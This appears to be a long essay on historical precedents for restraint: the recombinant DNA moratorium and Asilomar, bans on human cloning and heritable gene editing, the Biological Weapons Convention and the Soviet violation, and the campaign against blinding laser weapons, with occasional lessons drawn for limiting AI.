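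But restarting an old reactor is much easier than building one, and shorter licensing does not bring back experienced builders. The most recent attempts to build reactors in the United States are discouraging. Two reactors in South Carolina had cost $9 billion when their owners abandoned them in 2017. The estimated cost of the two at Vogtle, which began operating in 2023 and 2024, had already risen from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020.

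## Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In biology, the scientists doing the work were the first to hold back, whereas politicians and voters decided to give up nuclear power in Germany and Italy. In 1974, scientists stopped some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. People who want scientists to restrain themselves have cited the episode ever since, including in debates about human cloning and gene editing.

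### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He planned to put the combined DNA back into *E. coli*. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, complained that this was unsafe. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), Berg was annoyed but talked to colleagues and then shelved the experiment. The following year Herbert Boyer described a method that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at the meeting where he spoke voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the academy set up a committee under Berg.

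The committee replied in the journal *Science* with an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a new gene might spread among people and animals with unpredictable effects. The committee conceded that this was a "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists would have to postpone or abandon some worthwhile work. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to prepare guidelines.

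Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they all observed the halt, the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Nobody enforced it, so this means only that no violation came to light. The modest scope of the request helped. Grace reports that the committee kept its list short partly so that others would accept it.

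The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end it. On the last evening a law professor told them what they might be liable for if their research hurt anyone. This frightened them and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions in proportion to the estimated risk.

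| Containment level | Experiments it was for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists could assess and expected to be slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the organism more harmful | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of producing something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened host bacteria |
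| High | Potentially severe harm to workers or the public | Air locks, showers, treated exhaust and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

The weakened hosts were the main new idea. If researchers worked only with bacteria too feeble to survive outside the laboratory, an escape would matter much less, though these bacteria later proved hardier than people thought. The conference moved most animal-virus experiments, which the 1974 letter had wanted to defer altogether, to the moderate level. It held that nobody should yet clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, clone toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of any recombinant organism that could make a harmful product.

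That June, NIH (1976) turned the recommendations into guidelines that applied to its own laboratories and everyone it funded. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies complied although no law required it. Researchers with grants risked penalties. In 1980, after Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without permission, NIH restricted his funding.

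The rules soon looked too strict. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued them, says in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months they clearly needed revision. He thought the molecular biologists who drafted them should have consulted experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, could start an epidemic. But the guidelines had no procedure for changing them, and by then environmental groups, Congress and several city governments had taken an interest. The first revision did not take effect until January 1979.

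After that, the rules loosened quickly. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how NIH lowered the containment required for many experiments on the K-12 strain in 1980 and exempted K-12 work in 1981. About 80 per cent of all studies used that strain. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. NIH kept them mandatory for the institutions it funded but made them much weaker.

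In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee in charge of the guidelines, estimated that the whole episode had set the research back by two or three years at most. This is the judgement of one sympathetic participant, but it is plausible, since human insulin made by recombinant bacteria was on sale in the United States by the end of 1982. The benefit was also small. Grace found that the feared dangers were close to non-existent, though laboratories became safer in general. By 1977, Berg was unsure about the decision. "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," he said in an interview that Distillations magazine quotes, but he did not know whether he would do it again.

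The moratorium shows that a scientific community can stop promising work because of a speculative risk, without a law or a treaty, but not that it could stop for long. The scientists always meant to resume, and many of them wanted to act before Congress did. In 1977 and 1978, legislators introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research, some of which would have imposed a total moratorium, but none became law. The field was also small and mostly publicly funded. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* lists a small field and the threat of government action among the conditions that favour self-restraint. It finds only six historical cases that seem somewhat similar to AI development.

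### Cloning after Dolly

The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Berg and Baltimore thought the conference worked because it dealt only with scientific questions. Experiments could test whether *E. coli* K-12 was dangerous, and once they showed it was not, the reason for restraint was gone. Many objections to cloning or redesigning people do not depend on safety, so safety experiments cannot remove them.

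To clone an animal, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg, which holds nearly all its DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal to be copied. If the egg develops into an embryo, a surrogate mother can carry it to term. This is called reproductive cloning, and the offspring is in effect a much younger identical twin of the original animal. Scientists can also clone an embryo and take cells from it for research without starting a pregnancy.

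In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off as well. In 1998 the Council of Europe added a ban on human cloning to its new treaty on biomedicine, the Oviedo Convention, and Britain passed its own ban in 2001.

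France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning at the United Nations in 2001. Hardly any government wanted to defend the practice, but the United States and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for research, which Britain and several other countries would not accept. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The same disagreement prevented a federal law in the United States, where the House of Representatives twice voted to ban both kinds of cloning but the Senate passed no ban.

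Still, nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person, even in the United States, which had no federal statute against it, or in countries outside the European treaty. But the technical obstacles were formidable. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first two monkeys cloned by this method, after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogates. Anyone trying to produce one healthy human clone would have to expect many miscarriages and perhaps sick children. Few people have a strong reason to want a clone anyway.

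### Rules on heritable editing

Gene editing changes DNA inside a living cell. In the usual method, CRISPR, a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, the enzyme cuts it, and the cell's repair disables or alters the gene. Doctors already treat sickle-cell disease by editing patients' blood-forming cells, and patients don't pass those changes on to their children. An edit made in an early embryo can reach every cell of the resulting child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it. This is called heritable, or germline, editing.

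Some of the law on heritable gene editing came long before the technology. The Oviedo Convention, which opened for signature in 1997, forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of a person's descendants. About thirty European countries have ratified it. Britain never signed because it found the convention too strict, and Germany never signed because it found it too lax.

The United States restrains heritable editing through a clause in its annual budget. Anyone who wants to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a clinical trial. Since December 2015, Congress has barred the agency from spending money to consider such applications. The clause also treats any application as never received, so no trial can legally begin. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the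 full committee restored it within weeks.

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the policies of 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, 70 countries prohibited heritable editing outright, five more prohibited it with possible exceptions, and the rest had no clear position. None explicitly permitted it. Rules on editing embryos in the laboratory, without a pregnancy, were much looser. Eleven countries allowed it, 23 prohibited it (four of them with exceptions), six had unclear policies and 56 had none.

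These numbers are good evidence of what governments have written down, but weaker evidence of how firmly they would act. The survey counts guidelines and professional codes alongside laws, and Darnovsky and colleagues said in reply to a critic that they had classified the texts without examining each in its national context. Two of the researchers worked at the Center for Genetics and Society, which also campaigns on the issue and hoped the results would encourage a global agreement. China shows the problem with counting texts, because its health ministry's 2003 rule against reproductive use of edited embryos had no criminal penalty of its own.

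### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and he tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus need to enter cells. The medical case was poor because clinics could already prevent infection from the father by washing the sperm, and the edits did not reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people. A third edited child was born the following year.

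The norm against heritable gene editing failed to prevent He Jiankui's experiment. He had told several American scientists about his plans, and although some objected, none made the plans public. Afterwards, more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work in an open letter, and the organisers of the international summit where he presented it called it irresponsible. The government stopped his research and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, fined him 3 million yuan and sentenced him to three years in prison. Two collaborators received lighter sentences.

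The Chinese response matters because people often cite China as the country that would exploit technologies that other countries gave up. China had the first edited children and the scientist who knew how to make them, and it imprisoned him. In 2021 it made implanting edited or cloned human embryos a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Embarrassment abroad may have influenced the authorities as much as ethical conviction did, but the effect on other scientists would be much the same.

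Nobody is known to have followed He Jiankui in creating gene-edited babies. The most serious attempt came from Denis Rebrikov, a Russian geneticist, who said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for couples with inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he never reported a pregnancy. Also in 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called for a global moratorium on heritable editing. Their proposal would have let each country decide whether to allow it after a fixed period.

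He Jiankui's experiment is some evidence that more than technical difficulty was holding people back. Fertility clinics all over the world can handle embryos, and CRISPR is cheap. A scientist who cared only about being first could have tried at any time after about 2015, and as far as anyone knows, only he did. But because his experiment offered the parents so little, it is a poor test of whether the norm would hold if demand were strong.

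### How much countries gave up

Grace's 2022 post cites human cloning and genetic manipulation as a notable case of restraint. To her knowledge, countries have barely pursued either, even though doing so would make them more competitive, and they have held back without explicitly coordinating. If she is right about both the uncoordinated restraint and the competitive advantage, this precedent would be encouraging for people who think rivalry makes restraint impossible.

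She is mostly right about coordination. The European treaty is explicit coordination, and scientists have held international summits on gene editing since 2015, but no treaty binds the United States, China and Russia on this, and they arrived at similar positions separately.

Her claim about competitiveness is much harder to accept. A country that cloned its best scientists would wait at least twenty years for the clones to grow up, and they might not share the scientists' talents. Editing genes for intelligence is not yet practical, because intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect. So no government has turned down an available competitive advantage, and at most governments have declined to invest in research that might produce one decades from now.

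The case for editing out inherited disease is better, but most couples already have an alternative. A clinic can create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, test them, and transfer one without the disease. A parent with one copy of the Huntington's gene passes it on to half of the embryos on average, so the chance that all five embryos in a batch of five have it is 1 in 32. If both parents carry a faulty cystic fibrosis gene, a quarter of embryos will have the disease on average, and the chance that all five do is about 1 in 1,000. Editing would be the only way to have a healthy genetic child in a few unusual cases, such as when both parents have cystic fibrosis. It could also help couples who produce very few embryos.

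The safety problems were serious too. *Human germline gene editing needs global regulation* (2020) notes that CRISPR often edited only a small percentage of cells and could cut DNA in the wrong place, which might cause cancer. A doctor who makes such a mistake in an embryo cannot correct it later, and the child's own children may inherit it. When *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) was published, countries all agreed that heritable editing should not proceed, but the paper predicts that they will probably diverge if it proves safe and effective.

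Mitochondrial donation is a useful test of that prediction. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Some mutations in this DNA cause fatal diseases. To avoid passing these on, doctors can move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. The resulting child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA on to her own children. The procedure therefore makes a heritable genetic change without editing any genes.

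Britain legalised mitochondrial donation in 2015 after years of scientific review and public consultation, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births. Britain has strict rules on embryos, but it relaxed them once there were families who could benefit and reasonable evidence of safety. This suggests that much of the restraint on heritable changes has depended on the lack of good uses for them.

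The American budget clause, however, also blocks mitochondrial donation. The United States is thus forgoing a procedure that another country uses successfully, which makes this a firmer example of restraint than human cloning, though a small one because few families need the procedure. Doctors can also avoid the restriction by working abroad. In 2016 a doctor from New York announced that he had helped a couple have a baby this way by having the embryo transferred in Mexico.

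### Start-ups and the law in 2026

Some of the technical reasons for holding back are weakening. CRISPR normally cuts both strands of the DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes, including the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer method called base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Diena.lt's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai* ("Genetically edited babies"), a Lithuanian news report, describes two new studies that used it to edit human embryos more precisely. Amander Clark, a professor in Los Angeles who took no part in the studies, said that six years earlier she had seen no future for editing embryos and that the work had reopened the possibility. But base editing also weakens the case for editing embryos when it can treat the same disease after birth. In 2025 doctors used it to treat a baby with a severe metabolic disease.

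Entrepreneurs have started companies to pursue embryo editing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a June 2025 meeting in Berkeley where about 100 people, including investors, scientists and would-be parents, gathered. Some attendees wanted smarter and stronger children as well as healthy ones. The venue is a base for the rationalist community, whose online forum has a particular focus on the risks of AI, so worrying about one technology evidently does not make people cautious about all of them. Press reports that year identified Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as start-ups hoping to work on embryo editing. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

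Origin is still at an early stage. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reported that in September the company was taking stem cells from donated embryos and testing which editing tools could correct disease mutations in them. Tie argues that hundreds of millions of people have inherited diseases such as Huntington's and cystic fibrosis. That figure is a poor measure of demand for her product, since most couples at risk of passing on such a disease could use embryo screening. Investors may be betting on enhancement or on a change in what parents expect, but both are speculative.

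In May 2025, by contrast, two scientific societies for gene and cell therapy and a trade group for established companies in the field called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members sell or develop treatments for patients who are already born, so a scandal could hurt them far more than a ban would. In 1974, scientists similarly accepted limits on a few experiments, partly to protect the rest of their field.

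Legal restrictions have mostly stayed in place. China's criminal ban remains the biggest change since He's experiment, and Congress has kept the American clause. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines caused controversy because they seemed to allow heritable editing under certain conditions, although the country's National Health Act appears to forbid it. A start-up in New York can study edited embryos but cannot start a pregnancy with one unless Congress changes its mind or another country is willing to host a clinic. One such country might be enough, since couples already travel for fertility treatments they cannot get at home.

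## Biological weapons

In 1972, governments signed a treaty banning biological weapons, which spread disease on purpose using living germs or toxins, the poisons that some organisms make. Some of those governments had already built and tested such weapons. The United States had given up its own in 1969 and 1970, and nearly every country has since promised never to have any. The Soviet Union made the same promise and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, so both sides of the argument about restraint can cite the case.

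### The American programme

The United States started its biological weapons programme during the Second World War. By 1969 it had a research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a factory at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, and stocks of germs meant to kill people, make them ill or destroy crops. That October, staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, wrote in a summary for a policy review that a small amount of these weapons could infect hundreds of square miles. They also wrote that the weapons were relatively cheap. Replacing the decayed stock of one crop disease, for example, cost $800,000 a year.

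*Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis, notes that President Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme just when it "had finally reached fruition" after 25 years. In the 1960s the military had run large trials over the Pacific, with monkeys as targets, and the results encouraged the people in charge, so technical failure does not explain Nixon's decision.

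Public pressure came mostly from chemical weapons and the Vietnam War. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides there, and in March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near an army proving ground in Utah after a nerve gas test. Critics usually treated chemical and biological weapons as a single subject. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) shows from declassified papers that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review in April 1969 because he expected more criticism. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon called the review the first thorough one on the subject at presidential level. He had sat on the National Security Council for eight years under Eisenhower, and recalled that people there considered the topic taboo.

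### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

The council's staff found no clear military use for lethal germs. Nobody could predict their effects well or be confident of confining them to a target. They also act slowly, so a counterattack with them would take effect too late to do much good. In an all-out war the United States would already be using nuclear weapons, which would probably make germs redundant. Germs that only made people ill might help against an unprepared enemy that couldn't retaliate, but only if the United States was willing to use them first. The staff judged that the political costs of keeping a full capability would be "unacceptable".

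The four options ranged from keeping everything to keeping only defensive research. Laird's office recommended defensive research only, and every other agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services. The president's science advisers had already recommended that summer that the country renounce the weapons and destroy its stocks. If his speechwriter William Safire remembered correctly, Nixon's own view was that the United States would never use germs and would reply with nuclear weapons if anyone used them on Americans.

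In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, visited Fort Detrick as a consultant to the government's arms-control agency. An officer told him that germs were attractive because they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason to avoid them, because the United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had nothing to gain by developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction for others to copy. He helped organise a petition against chemical and biological weapons that about 5,000 scientists had signed by 1967. In 1969 he sent studies of the weapons' risks and limited usefulness to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague.

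It is hard to tell how much difference Meselson made. The council's staff noted that almost any industrial nation could produce biological weapons, but did not argue, as Meselson did, that American work would encourage others. The defence secretary and the science advisers were also moving towards renunciation through official channels. Meselson probably made an easy decision easier. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

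Nixon renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons on 25 November 1969. He said that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He limited future work to defence and backed a British draft treaty. He also enjoyed the politics of the decision and, according to Wampler, had Kissinger tell the White House staff the next day that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it.

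The announcement left the status of toxins unclear, because they are chemicals that living things produce. The army had 23,000 cartridges of one lethal toxin, although the Joint Chiefs thought only a different, incapacitating one deserved further research. *What Policy for Toxins?* circulated privately in January 1970, according to the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. One possibility was to give up toxins taken from organisms but keep the right to synthesise the same substances. Nixon renounced both kinds in February 1970. A factory that grew germs for their toxins would have looked much like a factory for germ weapons, so keeping one would have cast doubt on his earlier promise to give up germ weapons.

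The government intended to keep the option of returning to biological weapons. Kissinger's notes for an October meeting, published as the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, include the point that the country could quickly restart production with a research base and the existing factory in readiness. In practice the option became much weaker, because the army destroyed its stocks by 1973 and the government turned the Pine Bluff factory and part of Fort Detrick over to civilian research. The Central Intelligence Agency, however, disobeyed the order and kept a small collection of germs and toxins, which a Senate investigation exposed in 1975.

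### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons or the means to deliver them, and to destroy any they have. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of such weapons in war, but many countries had reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

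The convention bans germs and toxins of any type or quantity that protective or other peaceful purposes cannot justify. The exemption is necessary because vaccine makers have to grow dangerous germs and doctors have to study them. Because the ban is based on purpose rather than a list of germs, it also covers germs that nobody has yet discovered or made. But the same equipment can serve peaceful or hostile purposes, so an outsider who visits a laboratory has to judge what its owners intend.

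The Biological Weapons Convention gives no outsider the right to inspect a member's facilities. Members can consult each other, or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia made the only formal complaint so far, in 2022, about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it. The Soviet Union had always resisted inspections on its territory. The United States accepted a treaty without them partly because it had already decided to give up the weapons and thought it had little to lose. The convention has only a handful of permanent staff, based in Geneva, while the 1993 treaty against chemical weapons has an organisation of several hundred people with its own inspectors.

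Unlike the scientists who paused recombinant DNA research, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not plan to resume. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the convention and several other weapons and environmental treaties for precedents for how an AI agreement might end. None of them specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. Their exit terms mainly cover a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim.

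### The Soviet violation

The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States were the three governments formally in charge of the convention's documents. The Soviet Union had begun work on germ weapons in the 1920s. In 1973 and 1974, after signing the treaty but before ratifying it, the Soviet leadership began a huge expansion of that work. It created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines while its institutes developed weapons for the military. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later said that it employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites, and that the whole programme, including military laboratories and other ministries, employed about 60,000. Alibek is a defector, and specialists dispute some of his more dramatic claims, but foreign visits and other witnesses support his general account of the programme's size.

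Soviet officials seem to have suspected that the Americans were cheating too. Wampler suggests that the revelations about the CIA's stockpile were probably one motive for the Soviet programme. The revelations cannot explain why the programme expanded, because they came out in 1975, when Biopreparat already existed, but they may have helped to keep it going. The American decision to continue secret defensive research may also have helped. It allowed work on offensive methods where defence required it, and the Soviets had no way to check where that work stopped.

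In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and it killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took away hospital records. The United States alleged that an accident at a military laboratory in the city had caused the outbreak, but could not prove it. The CIA consulted Meselson about the outbreak in 1980. After Soviet doctors came to America in 1988 to defend the meat explanation, he was among the scientists who found it plausible.

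The proof came after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which showed that the victims had breathed the germs in, whereas bad meat would have infected the gut. Meselson's team visited the city in 1992 and 1993, interviewed survivors and families, and mapped where the victims had been in the daytime during the week before the first cases. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from the military laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction for much of 2 April. Meat sales could not have produced such a line. The team published its findings in *Science* in 1994.

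Western governments had learned about the programme itself from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, escaped to Britain in 1989, and Alibek reached the United States in 1992. After hearing Pasechnik's account, the British and American governments privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and got permission to visit four sites in 1991, but their hosts obstructed them. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. In 1992 he ordered an end to the offensive programme and said publicly that military work had caused the deaths. That year Russia also declared to the United Nations that the programme had run until March 1992.

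After the admission, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that the Soviet Union violated the treaty. The American government says that Russia and North Korea now have offensive programmes. Both countries deny this, and the American government has not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge.

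### Iraq

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the United Nations made that a condition of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. Its violation is therefore less clear in law than the Soviet one. Iraq had begun serious work in the mid-1980s, and by the start of the war it had filled about 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs. It did not use them, possibly because the American government had threatened severe retaliation, but Saddam Hussein's motives are uncertain.

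After the war, UN inspectors had powers that no arms-control treaty has given inspectors. They could go almost anywhere in Iraq without notice, and the Security Council backed them with sanctions. Iraq still denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. It admitted production in July 1995, after the inspectors traced imports that hospital use could not account for, and admitted filling weapons only in August, after Saddam's son-in-law defected. The episode shows that a determined government can hide a lot even from very intrusive inspectors, but that persistent inspectors can still uncover it.

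Before the 2003 invasion, American and British leaders made the opposite mistake by claiming that Iraq had an active programme. The American team that searched the country afterwards found no stocks and concluded that Iraq had abandoned the work in the mid-1990s. So when outsiders cannot check, they may miss a violation or fail to recognise that a country has stopped.

### Attempts to add verification

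The Soviet and Iraqi cases persuaded many governments that the convention needed a way to check compliance. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol under which countries would declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits, and submit to investigation if another member accused them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Wampler reports that the George W. Bush administration doubted that the protocol could verify compliance and feared that it would expose defensive research and companies' secrets.

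The first objection has some merit. If inspectors with sweeping powers needed four years in Iraq, occasional visits would probably not catch a small, careful programme. But Biopreparat was large and hard to explain, and regular declarations and visits would at least have made it riskier and more expensive to run. The other members could have continued with the protocol without the United States, but they dropped it.

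Members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they set up a working group. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system, though he gave few details. The working group met in August 2026 for its second-to-last session. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed on most of the draft text but had only five working days left, in December, before the group's mandate ran out. An Italian ambassador who had chaired the 2022 conference warned that without agreement the process risked "imploding", and some delegates were privately wondering whether to pursue the subject under the Geneva Protocol instead.

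Even if members adopt the draft, the gains would be modest. It would create one standing body to help them with peaceful uses of biology and another to review new science. More than fifty years after the convention came into existence, delegates discussing verification have mostly been negotiating a list of topics for later discussions.

### Whether the ban restrained anyone

Supporters of the convention point to how rarely countries have these weapons. Almost 190 states have joined, a handful of violations have come to light, and no government claims a right to biological weapons. By contrast, nine countries have nuclear weapons, and most say so openly. Even violators of the convention acknowledge the rule by hiding what they do. The Soviet leadership paid for an elaborate civilian disguise, and Yeltsin closed the programme rather than defend it as necessary. This is good evidence that the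 ban made the weapons disreputable, but weaker evidence that it kept many countries from having them, because most members never had a reason to want them. Britain did have an offensive programme, but dropped it in the 1950s, long before the treaty.

Sceptics of arms control argue that governments ban only weapons of low military value. If that is right, the convention bound countries that had already lost interest in biological weapons, and it is little evidence of whether they would give up something they wanted. People make the same argument about the ban on blinding laser weapons. The documents support it unusually well for biological weapons. A month before Nixon renounced lethal germs, the council's staff wrote that they had no clearly defined military utility, so this was not a judgment officials reached only afterwards. The staff also believed that no other country regarded such weapons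 as important to its security.

Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons is even stronger evidence. His officials reviewed them together with biological weapons, and they had attracted at least as much public anger. But commanders thought they might need gas to answer a Soviet gas attack in Europe, so Nixon kept the stockpile and promised only not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first. He also continued to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, where the military found them helpful. He completely gave up only biological weapons, which his advisers thought were useless.

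Low value cannot be the whole explanation, though. The United States had had both nuclear weapons and germ weapons since the 1940s, and germs had always been slow and hard to control. If that were enough to end the programme, it could have done so in 1959. By 1969 the weapons had become politically damaging, and a new president was willing to review them. Without that pressure the government would probably have continued the programme out of habit, since it was cheap and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep it. The moral objection seems to have outweighed the weapons' benefit, but only a small one.

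The Soviet Union is a harder case for the sceptics. It too had thousands of nuclear weapons, yet it spent heavily on biological weapons for two decades. How its commanders planned to use them remains unclear, and the programme may have owed more to ambitious scientists and secretive ministries than to military need. Even so, a weapon's value depends on who is judging it. Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, had a more obvious use for biological weapons as a deterrent. If the sceptics count a weapon as low in value whenever a government agrees to give it up, their claim becomes true by definition. Testing it requires a government that wanted biological weapons but avoided them because of the treaty, and such a government would have little reason to disclose this.

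A darker interpretation is that the convention gave the Soviet Union cover to cheat. Biopreparat grew up just after the Soviet Union signed, and operated for about fifteen years before anyone outside had a detailed account of it. During that time the Soviet government could present itself as a sponsor of disarmament, while the United States had no comparable programme and no right to inspect Soviet sites. But Nixon had already given up American biological weapons before the treaty, and presumably would have done so even if no treaty had followed. The convention made the Soviet programme illegal, which gave Britain and the United States grounds to press Gorbachev once Pasechnik had disclosed it. Without the convention, the same Soviet programme might have existed more openly, perhaps along with several others.

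The American renunciation is a doubtful fit for AI Impacts' definition of a resisted temptation, because the expected military value was low and part of the feared harm, an uncontrollable epidemic, might have fallen on Americans themselves. It is a better example of a great power accepting an agreement that it could not verify. The United States could take that risk because its nuclear weapons protected it whether or not the Soviet Union complied. The Soviet Union broke the agreement, and the main known victims were the Soviet citizens who died in Sverdlovsk. A country that feared falling behind in AI would have no such protection against a rival that cheated, so an agreement to limit AI would depend much more on verification than this one did.

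## Blinding laser weapons

Armies have used lasers since the Vietnam War, mainly to measure distances and guide bombs. In the 1980s some began developing lasers to aim at people's eyes. The eye focuses a beam onto the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back, which makes even weak beams dangerous. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), looking directly into a low-power beam can destroy the part of the retina that sees fine detail, and stronger beams can cause bleeding inside the eye and permanent loss of sight. Governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in October 1995, before any confirmed use in battle. Campaigners have cited the ban ever since as proof that states can prohibit a weapon in advance.

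### How close the weapons were

*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had campaigned for the ban, describes two portable systems that were nearly ready for sale or production in 1995. The Chinese arms company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia that spring. Its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as one of the main uses. The American system, the Laser Countermeasure System, fitted onto an M16 rifle. It was officially meant to find and jam enemy sights and sensors, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away, and the army had not ruled out using it that way. The army hoped to get approval for full production in June 1995, but Congress delayed the decision.

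Britain had gone further, putting a laser on some of its warships in the early 1980s to dazzle attacking pilots. It later withdrew the laser. So governments banned blinding lasers after they had been built but, as far as is known, before anyone had used them in combat. Even so, Doswald-Beck found only one earlier ban of this kind, an 1868 declaration against small exploding bullets.

### The campaign

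In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a draft resolution at an international Red Cross conference that would have declared it illegal to use laser weapons against people. A few governments interested in the weapons objected, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. Sweden tried again at the United Nations that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

The ICRC read military journals, found that laser weapons really were being developed, and held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts studied how the lasers worked, how they damaged the eye, and how blindness compared with other wounds. The comparison mattered because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, disagreed about whether the existing rule against unnecessary suffering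 already made blinding lasers illegal. The great majority of those present still wanted a specific rule, and suggested adding it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons.

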